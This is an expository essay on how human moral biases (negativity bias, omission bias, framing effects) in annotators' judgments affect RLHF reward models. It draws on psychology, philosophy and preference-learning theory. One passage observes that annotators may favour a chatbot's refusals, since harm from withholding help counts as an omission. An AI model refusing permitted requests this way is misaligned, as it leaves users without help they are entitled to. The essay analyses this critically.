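A fairer test of potency compares people who deliberately do good with people who deliberately do equally serious wrong. Guglielmo and Malle (2019) attempted this in four studies in *Asymmetric morality*. For the second study, they collected ratings of how good or bad various acts were, then paired good and bad acts rated almost equally far from zero. For instance, setting fire to one's house for the insurance money was rated as far below zero as paying a month's rent for a family facing eviction was above it.

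The results were mixed. In the first study, 182 students gave bad acts an average of 3.71 points of blame out of 5 and good acts 2.89 points of praise. In the second, 92 adults at a transit centre judged the carefully paired acts and gave almost equal blame (4.21 out of 7) and praise (3.99). The gap returned in the third study. In the fourth, online workers read sentences that differed only in the verb. For example, Tracy decided either to steal from a children's charity or to donate to it. Workers who answered only one kind of question blamed more than they praised, but those who switched between questions about blame, praise and intention showed no clear gap.

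Averaged over all the samples, the difference was d = 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen blame rating would exceed a randomly chosen praise rating about 60% of the time. The difference is far smaller than the gap in Knobe's experiments, which suggests that much of that gap came from the chairman's attitude. However, the method could also hide part of the asymmetry, because it pairs acts by how good or bad they seem. If people already see a theft as worse than an equally large gift is good, the pairing removes that difference before blame and praise are compared.

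Guglielmo and Malle found steadier evidence that people make finer distinctions when they blame than when they praise. Participants judged someone who merely thought about a good or bad act, wanted to do it, or planned it. In the third study, average blame rose from 1.20 for thinking to 1.88 for wanting and 2.51 for planning, while praise was 1.28, 1.24 and 1.58. Across three samples combined, the two slopes differed by d = 0.67. This also fits Rozin and Royzman's idea of a steeper gradient, since blame grows faster as the act comes closer. For mere thoughts, blame was stronger than praise in the first study but not in the second or third.

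Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also conclude that people examine someone's state of mind more strictly when blaming than when praising. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, found 22 published papers comparing reactions to good and bad acts, 20 of which contained an asymmetry of the kind they expected. They argue that people look closely at what someone caused and intended before blaming them, because wrongful blame can end a friendship or provoke retaliation. They also argue that undeserved praise does little harm, and that people use praise mainly to build relationships with those who seem trustworthy. People therefore care about a helper's motives and will withhold praise from a generous act that looks self-interested.

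People care much less about how much good an act did than about how much harm it did. In one set of experiments that Anderson and colleagues review, people thought better of a player in a money-sharing game the more the player shared, up to an equal split. They thought no better of a player who gave everything away than of one who shared equally. In another set, people judged breaking a promise as worse than keeping it, but exceeding the promise as no better than keeping it.

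These findings suggest that if annotators rated acts one at a time, from "very wrong" to "very good", they would give good acts similar ratings. They might rate a generous act and an extraordinarily generous one the same, but rate a small theft and a large one differently. A model trained on such ratings would have little evidence about how much better one good act is than another. Asking annotators to compare acts should provide more evidence, because Anderson and colleagues report that people take the size of a benefit into account when they see two good acts side by side. The labels in the commonsense part of ETHICS provide even less information than ratings would, since they mark only whether an act is clearly wrong.

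Ratings could also cluster at "very wrong", despite the finer distinctions people make about blame. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments in which 6,075 American adults judged wrongs of different severity. People who judged the lesser wrong first readily condemned the worse one more strongly, but people who judged the worse one first often condemned both equally. An annotator who has just rated an assault might therefore give an insult nearly the same score. Shuffling the cases would spread this effect across the dataset without removing it, and annotators would rate minor wrongs as more serious on average than if they had always seen those wrongs first.

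Judgments about some topics would bunch together regardless of order. Anderson and colleagues note that when people judge violations of sexual taboos and other purity norms, they often condemn a single offence as much as many, and an accidental offence as much as a deliberate one.

### How much good makes up for a wrong?

Most people have done both good and bad things, so judging a person usually means weighing the two together. In a survey reported by Rozin and Royzman, a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25 lives, each saved on a separate occasion and at the risk of the murderer's own life.

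This number does not mean that people value one life lost as much as 25 lives saved. Forgiveness is a response to a person, and someone may think that a murderer has done far more good than harm overall and still deserves no forgiveness. As Rozin and Royzman describe it, the survey also did not establish how much credit people give for a single rescue by itself, so the answer could reflect potency as easily as dominance.

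They also describe an informal test with just fourteen students. Each imagined a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All fourteen refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, none gave a number below 800. In another version, ten people would each get a minute of pleasure, and all but one student said no number of people would be enough.

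Evidence for dominance is stronger in research on first impressions, where participants judge someone from a list of traits or acts. But Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis found that bad traits carried extra weight only when they appeared alongside good ones. They found no negativity bias when they compared people described only by good traits with people described only by bad ones.

A chatbot's reply can also mix good and bad. It might give a grieving user sound advice and several kind sentences, but also one callous remark. Annotators may react as they do to a person with one serious fault and reject the reply however kind the rest of it is, even if they agree with the advice. Kupfer et al. describe research in which participants thought it right to kill one person to save others but thought badly of the character of someone who wanted to do it.

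Ordinary preference comparisons could show whether annotators only give callousness a large weight or let it dominate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when annotators compare a plain reply with an altered one, they choose the altered version 12% of the time if it adds a callous sentence and 62% of the time if it adds a kind one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to score differences of about −2 and +0.5. If every further kind sentence added another 0.5, four of them would offset the callous one, and a reply containing all five should win half of its comparisons with the plain reply. If it won only 20%, the mixture would score lower than the sum of its parts. A developer would also have to test the four kind sentences without the callous one, in case annotators stop giving credit after the first or second.

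A preference pair records only which reply the rater preferred, so weighing faults more heavily than strengths can't change the label when one reply is better in every respect. It can change the label only when a reply has both a serious fault and a compensating strength, such as an answer that is blunt but more accurate.

### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

The students who refused to press the button may also have been influenced by omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Pressing the button means hurting someone, while refusing leaves everyone as they were. Researchers have since looked for this bias in language models as well as in people.

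In 1991 Spranca, Minsk and Baron published what became the standard demonstration. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it. His intention and the outcome are the same in both endings, but many participants thought it worse to recommend the dressing than to keep quiet.

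Ritov and Baron found a similar pattern in decisions about vaccination. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but might itself cause some deaths. If only the number of deaths matters, the vaccine is worth giving as long as it kills fewer than 10 in every 10,000. Many people would accept it only if it killed far fewer, and some only if it caused no deaths.

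Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 results from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The average difference between action and inaction was 0.45 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, or about 60% against 40% on an evenly split question. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, or about 53% against 47% to about 67% against 33%. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they decided what to do. Some tests pointed to publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections. Earlier findings had been inconsistent, and there were too few studies to show clearly what makes the bias larger or smaller.

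Omission bias is weaker for good deeds, meaning that the difference between acting and not acting affects praise less than blame. In a study that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants judged scenarios in which a runaway cart was about to hit several people. They put more blame on someone who stepped out of the cart's path, letting it hit the others, than on someone who failed to jump in front of it. But they gave similar praise to someone who jumped in front of the cart and someone already in its path who stayed there.

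Omission bias inclines people to leave the trolley alone, because diverting it kills someone by acting. Since 81% of people in the 42-country survey endorsed diverting it in the switch version, the difference between one death and five must often outweigh the bias. Support for pushing someone off the footbridge was much lower, and omission bias alone can't explain that gap, because both versions require an act. If an annotator prefers the advice to leave the trolley alone, we can't tell from the label whether the reason was omission bias or some other objection to the sacrifice.

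The bias is likely to matter more in everyday chatbot data, where doing nothing also carries a risk. Annotators comparing a reply that recommends a treatment with rare side effects and one that recommends waiting might favour waiting even when it is more dangerous. They might favour a chatbot's refusal to answer for the same reason. A refusal can harm a user by withholding useful information, but because this is an omission, annotators may count the harm for less than harm from following a bad answer, or not notice it at all.

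## When is a pattern in moral judgment an error and when is it a value?

An annotator may prefer advice to wait over advice to take a treatment with rare side effects. This preference may be a mistake, or it may reflect the belief, shared by many moral philosophers, that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Psychologists call the pattern omission bias, but that label doesn't show that it is an error. A bias is a departure from some standard, so a developer who wants to remove one from training data has to say what the standard is and why it is the right one.

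### Consistency

The least contested standard is consistency. We can tell without a moral theory that a person who gives opposite verdicts on truly equivalent descriptions has made at least one mistake. The standard is stricter for verdicts than for choices, because someone who thinks the two programmes in the disease problem are equally good could choose a different one under each wording without contradicting herself.

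Consistency does not show which verdict is mistaken. A developer could remove the framing effect from a model's answers to the disease problem by training it to choose the certain option under both wordings, to choose the gamble under both, or to rate the two options as equal. All three would work, but choosing among them requires a view about gambling with lives, which framing experiments cannot supply. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that correcting any cognitive bias involves a moral choice of this kind. They imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car biased towards inaction would keep going, but neither keeping going nor turning is morally neutral.

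They also doubt that framing effects are always errors, since a doctor may have good reason, given the alternatives, to describe a treatment by its survival rate or by its death rate. But then the choice of words gives the patient information, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. Their other suggestion is to keep the biases that work well in practice, though they acknowledge that somebody must still decide which results count as good.

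### Doing harm and allowing it

Omission bias, like negativity bias, can pass the test of consistency. Whether it is a mistake depends on an old dispute in ethics over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if it is no worse, there should be no moral objection to bombing civilians when this would reduce the total number of deaths in a war, but there should be an outcry over the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Nearly all their opponents disagree. A developer who treats omission bias as an error in every case has therefore sided with the consequentialists, perhaps without realizing it.

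One of the best arguments for the distinction between doing harm and allowing it comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who started from the idea that a person's body belongs to that person. If only the sum of people's interests mattered, surgeons could take one healthy person's organs whenever several patients needed them, and everyone's body would in effect be common property. Critics reply that this shows only that morality must limit what people may do to one another for the general good, not why the limit should fall on doing harm. Defenders can answer that a body belongs to someone only if others may not intrude on it, and that a person who merely fails to help has not intruded.

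The best-known argument against the distinction compares two cases that are otherwise alike. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels described a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who goes in with the same plan but sees the child slip, hit his head and drown, and does nothing. The second man seems no better than the first. The psychologists' story of the tennis player and the salad dressing has the same structure, and they likewise inferred that people who judge its two endings differently are making a mistake. But both of Rachels's men want the child dead, and that could be bad enough to hide a difference that matters when nobody wants anyone to die.

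Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill object to the distinction between doing and allowing harm because of what it implies. Ordinary acts, such as driving to a shop, set off long chains of events that probably contribute to somebody's death in the distant future. If doing harm is especially bad, people should apparently act as little as possible. One reply is that the same acts are just as likely to bring unforeseeable benefits. But Mogensen and MacAskill argue that doing good doesn't have the special significance that doing harm has, so the benefits would not cancel the harms (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, 2025). Ordinary people's judgments show a similar asymmetry, since omission bias is weaker for good deeds than for bad ones.

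Reluctance to cause harm could be an error when parents refuse a vaccine and still be a defensible value in the footbridge case. Suppose a vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000 but prevents a disease that would kill 10. Before anyone knows which children will react badly, every child is safer with the vaccine. Nobody is sacrificing one child for another, so Quinn's argument gives parents little reason to refuse. In the footbridge case, the man who falls gains nothing from his death, so the argument applies fully.

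People could also be right that doing harm is worse than allowing it and still exaggerate the difference. Quinn's argument doesn't establish how much worse causing a death is than allowing one. If it were twice as bad and people treated it as five times as bad, their judgments would contain both a value and a bias, and a developer who removed the whole effect would remove both.

### Suffering and happiness

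Negativity bias has philosophical defenders too. Karl Popper argued in 1945 that suffering gives us a direct moral reason to help, and that we have no comparable reason to make a contented person happier. Most people likewise think a doctor should treat a patient in agony before improving the mood of ten healthy people, even if the ten small improvements would add up to a greater benefit. If Popper is right, the students who refused to cause a minute of intense pain for the sake of someone else's pleasure were applying a sound principle.

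The main objection is about how far to take the principle. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in reply to Popper that if only suffering counted, the best way to prevent it would be to kill everyone painlessly. Few defenders think only suffering counts, but anyone who gives it extra weight has to say how much.

The phrase "bad things and good things of equal size" is also ambiguous. If the size of a pain already reflects how much it matters to the person who feels it, giving pains extra weight counts part of the pain twice. If size means only intensity, a pain and a pleasure of equal intensity may well differ in importance, and people who treat them differently may be right to do so.

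Popper's argument also covers only part of what psychologists include under negativity bias. It gives a reason to relieve pain before adding pleasure, but it would take a separate argument to justify letting one callous sentence outweigh everything else in a chatbot's reply, and another to justify blaming a theft more than one praises an equally large gift.

### Can the origin of a judgment discredit it?

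Some philosophers try to settle such disputes by asking where the judgments came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the method with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped some of our values and that selection does not track moral truth, and the conclusion is that those values are unjustified.

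Local debunking arguments challenge particular values. Dale and Saad list arguments against egoism, retribution and the preference for our own species. They also list Joshua Greene's argument that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones. Deontological values include limits on harming people even for a good result, so Greene's argument also challenges the main defence of omission bias. A debunker might add that our ancestors could see and punish harmful acts more easily than harmful omissions, so people would have come to condemn acts more strongly whether or not acts are worse.

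But selection presumably shaped the debunker's values as well, including the concern for other people's welfare that consequentialists rely on. Guy Kahane argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that nobody can use local arguments in good conscience until they have answered the global argument, which applies the same reasoning to all values. He adds that a successful answer might leave no room for local arguments either. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the same complaint about Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use evolution to undermine special duties to family and friends but exempt their own belief in impartial benevolence. If their evolutionary argument works, opponents can also use it against impartial benevolence, and any successful defence of that belief would protect common-sense morality too.

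One way to avoid this problem is to say that moral facts depend on human attitudes. Rules of etiquette came from historical accidents, and nobody thinks this makes them false. Dale and Saad warn that this does not protect every moral belief. Suppose moral truths are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. If someone would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once she learned why she believes it, her belief would be false even though morality depends on attitudes.

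Debunking a moral judgment by explaining its cause works best when everyone already agrees that the cause is morally irrelevant. If describing the same facts with "saved" instead of "killed" changes a judgment, that explanation discredits the judgment because neither side thinks the wording matters. With omission bias, the cause is the difference between acting and not acting, and people disagree about whether that difference matters. Explaining where the distinction comes from can reasonably lower someone's confidence in it, but cannot show that it is an error without a prior view about what is morally relevant.

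Dale and Saad also give a practical reason for caution. An AI system that learned to discard favouritism towards our own species as a relic of tribal instincts might go on to dismiss the importance we give to friends and family, which has similar roots. They recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

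### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program cannot work out from a person's choices alone what she values and where she goes wrong. A developer therefore cannot avoid the philosophical question by collecting more of those choices.

They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, represents what she values. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all her rationality, mistakes and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work backwards to p and R. Two descriptions of a parent deciding about vaccines show the problem:

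- *She values inaction:* a death she causes matters three times as much to her as a death she allows, and she chooses without error.
- *She values outcomes but is biased towards inaction:* all deaths matter equally to her, but when she chooses, she mistakenly triples the deaths she would cause.

If the disease would kill 10 children in 10,000, both descriptions predict that she will accept a vaccine that kills 3 and refuse one that kills 4, since three times 3 is less than 10 and three times 4 is more. They also make the same predictions about every other vaccine. But an assistant should respect her refusal if it thinks she values inaction, and try to talk her out of it if it thinks she is biased.

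More generally, the theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. Without assumptions about how rational people are, then, their behaviour rules out no values. Whatever an AI system does based on this evidence, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function compatible with everything it has observed.

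This problem differs from a more familiar one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even when researchers assume a model of rational choice, choices reveal only differences in value, and many reward functions fit the same data. Observing people in different environments can sometimes rule out some of those functions, but it would not help with the parent, because the two descriptions of her predict the same behavior in every environment.

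Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not show which of its behaviors are errors and which reflect its values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, after which the machine presses a different button. The machine's whole program is known, but it fits three accounts: the machine wants to press the original button and the switch overrides its wishes, it wants to press the other button and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch changes what it wants.

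### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the parent's two descriptions are almost equally simple. Both programs need the number three and an instruction to apply it to deaths caused by acting. They differ only in whether the instruction belongs to her values or to her planner.

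Absurd descriptions can tie with reasonable ones too. If we take any reasonable account of a person, reverse all her values, and add that she always does the opposite of what would serve them, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is little more than two minus signs longer. So we can't even use simplicity to tell what people want from its exact opposite. Some empty descriptions are also among the simplest, such as one in which a person values nothing and just happens to behave as she does.

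Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable description would be more complex than these empty ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Critics have replied that the reasonable description might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, and that similar reasoning would discredit the search for simple laws in physics. These objections weaken the conjecture somewhat, but they don't affect the problem of reversed values. According to a note introducing Armstrong's article, the proof concerns this one measure of simplicity, and only suggests that the methods machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models would fail too.

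The theorem still applies if we ask people which of their judgments they regard as mistakes, because their answers are more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. But the theorem doesn't rule out recognising a bias. People regularly judge one another irrational and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A developer has to supply some of them because they can't be inferred from the data.

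Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program built on it would treat many errors as shortcuts and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. If the parent dropped her objection to the vaccine after an hour's thought, the program would be more likely to classify it as a bias than if she kept it, when it would be more likely to classify it as a value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) instead uses the way values support one another to infer unknown values from known ones. If the parent cares about vaccines only because she wants her child to live, her refusal fits badly with her other values. Both proposals are plausible, but they assume that a person's real values are the ones she would hold if she were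 more thoughtful or more coherent, and a defender of firm moral intuitions could reject that.

### Are preferences the right target?

These problems are especially awkward for developers who hope to avoid moral questions by building AI that satisfies people's preferences. Economists have long tried to separate genuine preferences from distorted ones, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that every such method relies on judgments about human flourishing that come from outside the preferences.

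Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target because a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons and values people construct it from. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly criticizes RLHF for treating a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators mostly judge how well a reply meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. If so, a label can be wrong in a way that a preference cannot, because an annotator can misjudge whether a reply is harmful.

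Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, also argues against aligning AI with aggregated preferences, and favors aligning it with what people aspire to on reflection, such as accuracy over flattery. Both proposals give developers a reason to overrule some of the labels they collect, but they don't settle the dispute about omissions. People negotiating the standards of a good assistant must still decide whether a harmful refusal is as bad as an equally harmful answer.

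### What are annotators for?

Whether a pattern is a defect also depends on why the developer asked for people's judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can exercise authority, deciding how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne leaves open how much of the bias in trained models comes from confusing these roles, but whether omission bias counts as a defect depends on which role the annotators play.

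| Role | Purpose of a label | When omission bias is a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | To predict the designers' verdict | When the designers do not share it |
| Evidence about facts | To find out what is true | When doing harm is really no worse than allowing it |
| Evidence about a community | To find out what its members believe | When annotators have it more or less strongly than the community |
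| Authority | To decide how the system should behave | When annotators do not represent the public, or their view of harm is unreasonable |

If designers who care only about outcomes hire annotators to apply the designers' own judgments to new cases, they can overrule a label that favours inaction without further argument. If they have asked a representative group to decide, they cannot discard the same label merely because they disagree with it, just as an opinion pollster could not remove omission bias from the results without falsifying them.

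Real projects differ in the role they give annotators. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement. On that reading, the workers' 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers is not in itself a failure, as it would be if their job had been to reproduce the researchers' views.

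Coyne suggests choosing the annotators' role according to the question. Their judgments can serve as evidence when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a dose is toxic, or when a community's own standards settle it, such as whether a word is offensive. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne recommends extension or authority. The dispute over doing and allowing harm is long-standing, but philosophers also disagree about whether it has a correct answer that someone could discover. A developer therefore cannot choose a role for annotators in this dispute without taking some position on what moral judgments are about.

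Mixing the roles can mislead the public. Coyne warns of developers who advertise independent human judgment but keep control themselves, so that responsibility for harm appears to pass to the annotators. A company would do this if it claimed that a representative sample of the public decided how its chatbot weighs action against inaction, but adjusted their answers to remove omission bias.

Framing effects are harder to excuse, whichever role the judgments play. Designers who want their own moral view extended do not want it to depend on whether a question mentions how many people are saved or how many die, and a fact about right and wrong cannot depend on that either. A pollster can report that opinion changes with the wording, but not that responses to one wording show what the community believes. If a representative group would decide the opposite way on an equivalent question, whoever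 wrote the question has made part of the decision for them.

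## What does a reward model learn from biased judgments?

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% chose it when they were described as lives lost. A reward model trained on such answers could favour the certain option, favour the gamble, or switch between them depending on the wording. The result depends on how many cases use each wording and whether the model's input includes the wording, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

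### Random and systematic error

Systematic errors push many annotators towards the same option, so they do not cancel out over many labels as random errors do, such as a misread reply or a wrong click.

Suppose each annotator chooses option A with probability p. The share of n independent annotators who choose A typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one-half, that is 5 percentage points for 100 annotators and 0.5 percentage points for 10,000. If a bias raises everyone's probability to p + δ, the share approaches p + δ as n grows, so adding annotators doesn't reduce the error of δ.

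A bias that affects only some of the labels is diluted but doesn't disappear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose preferences change because their work distresses them. If this affects a fraction f of the labels, and the share of those labels favoring one response shifts by δ, the overall share shifts by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, the overall share shifts by 3 points, however large the dataset is. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data.

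Random errors also do some damage. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the share of wrong labels doesn't shrink as a dataset grows. If annotators reversed a random 30% of their verdicts, the 81% majority for diverting the trolley would fall to about 62% (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.19), and the gap between the two scores would fall from 1.45 to about 0.5. Diverting would still score higher, because random reversals can't change which option wins unless they affect at least half the labels.

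Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by reversing labels in four public datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% without crossing it. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise. However, 79% of a model's best accuracy can be little better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A model that was right 65% of the time, for example, would fall to 51%.

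*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that random error leaves the ranking of options intact when the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Framing effects and omission bias break this condition, because describing outcomes as lives saved favours the certain option and omission bias favours doing nothing.

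### Adding the bias to the formula

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a systematic push, but it is easy to add one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that annotators' choices would reflect without the bias, and b is the push towards A. In the disease problem, let A be the certain option, and suppose the lives-saved wording adds b while the lives-lost wording subtracts b. The 72% share choosing A under the lives-saved wording corresponds to a total gap of 0.94, and the 22% share under the lives-lost wording to −1.27. Then r(A) − r(B) + b = 0.94 and r(A) − r(B) − b = −1.27, so the unbiased gap is about −0.16 and b is about 1.11. Without the bias, about 46% of people would choose the certain option.

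That answer depends on the assumption that the two wordings distort people's choices by the same amount. If the lives-saved wording were neutral and only the lives-lost wording distorted choices, the unbiased gap would be 0.94, and most people would favour the certain option. The labels fit both accounts equally well, just as the parent's vaccine choices fitted two accounts of her values.

A standard reward model fits only the total of the two parts, so what it learns depends on how the frame enters the data.

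When the model's input includes the wording, a sufficiently flexible model can learn to predict 72% for one wording and 22% for the other. These predictions are accurate but morally inconsistent. A chatbot trained on the model's scores would tend to recommend the certain programme to a user who asks about lives saved and the gamble to a user who asks about deaths. Lambert notes that RLHF relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem to justify representing preferences by a single score. The theorem requires preferences to be consistent in several ways, and he lists dependence on framing among the reasons annotators' preferences don't meet these conditions.

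Often the model doesn't receive the frame. A dataset may record the number of victims in a dilemma but not the sentence that described them. Order effects are usually hidden too, because a reward model scores each pair separately, without the case that the annotator judged just before. The model can then learn only one gap for the disease problem, and that gap depends on how often each wording appeared:

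| Share of training cases worded as lives saved | Predicted share choosing the certain option | Option with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | Gamble |
| 50% | 47% | Gamble |
| 80% | 62% | Certain option |
| 100% | 72% | Certain option |

The 47% is the average of 72% and 22%, and the 62% is 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 22%. The model's preferred programme changes when lives-saved cases make up more than 56% of the total. The share of lives-saved cases could result from a habit of the person who wrote the cases rather than from anyone's view about gambling with lives.

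A bias is hardest to remove when it always affects the same option. Suppose every trolley case in a dataset describes diverting the trolley as killing one person, and none describes it as saving five. The effect of that wording then becomes part of the score for diverting, however many labels there are. A developer could separate the effect of the wording from the judgment of diverting by rewording some of the cases. Rewording can't do the same for omission bias, because pushing a man off a bridge is an act however one describes it, and turning it into an omission would change the case.

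### What hidden influences do to the scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an unrecorded frame, the annotator's identity, or the task instructions. They proved that with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. With only two options, as in the disease problem, the option with more than half of the pooled labels wins, so the result can depend on how many labels came from each wording.

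This rule can neglect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 richer students each lose one unit of benefit because the mention wastes a little of their time, while 20 poorer students each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm, 400 units against 80, but 80% of the students would prefer an answer without it, so the reward model would score the mention lower.

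A bias can determine what the model learns in the same way. If a slight reluctance to act leads 60% of annotators to prefer not diverting the trolley, their labels outweigh those of the other 40%, even if the minority is certain that diverting it is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

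"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests detecting hidden context by training the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. The paper tests this on Anthropic's early comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and 77% for harmlessness alone. Training on both sets together, without labels showing which was which, lowered the figure to 53%.

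The same method could reveal a hidden frame, because the 72% and 22% would look like unexplained disagreement. But a bias that nearly every annotator has in every case produces no disagreement, so the method could not detect it.

### What a wrong model of the annotator costs

The standard formula ignores systematic bias in annotators' judgments, which can distort the reward model's scores. The two main studies of this problem examine programs that infer people's values from their actions in games and simulated driving, so they apply to moral judgments only by analogy.

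*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the person's assumed and real behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred values. But the proof relies on an imaginary person who departs from the assumed behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

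Hong and colleagues' second result is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average mismatch between assumed and real behaviour. Roughly, the condition rules out a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Many simulated biases satisfied the condition, though they also found simple cases that did not.

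The result shows that the error is proportional to the bias, but the error can still be large. In the extended Bradley–Terry formula, a model that ignores a constant bias of b misestimates the gap between two options by exactly b. For the disease problem, the error would be about 1.11, about three-quarters the size of the 1.45 gap between diverting the trolley and leaving it alone.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known values and known biases, and tested how well a program could infer those values from their behaviour. When the program modelled a biased person as rational apart from random noise, its conclusions could be worse than the guess it started with.

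However, when the program had the right model of the bias, it could often learn more easily from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In the driving simulation, a rational driver merged the same way whether or not they cared much about speed. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake if they cared about speed and merged normally if they did not, so their behaviour revealed more about their preferences.

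Preference learning benefits from annotators' random errors. If annotators always chose the better answer, their labels would never show how much better it was. But they make more of these errors when the answers are close in quality, so the error rate gives information about the size of the gap.

In the small random problems where Chan and colleagues compared all the biases, every type helped inference at some strength except loss aversion, an exaggerated response to losses. Loss aversion is the simulated bias most similar to negativity bias, so a developer shouldn't expect negativity bias to make annotators more informative.

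In many of the simulations, the program did much better than under the standard assumption when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. If a developer had only lives-saved labels for the disease problem and corrected for a push of 0.8 when the real push was 1.11, the estimated gap would be 0.14. This is much closer to −0.16 than the uncorrected 0.94, although it still favours the wrong option. The developer would also have to know that the wording is a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't be learned from choices alone.

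### How a bias can grow
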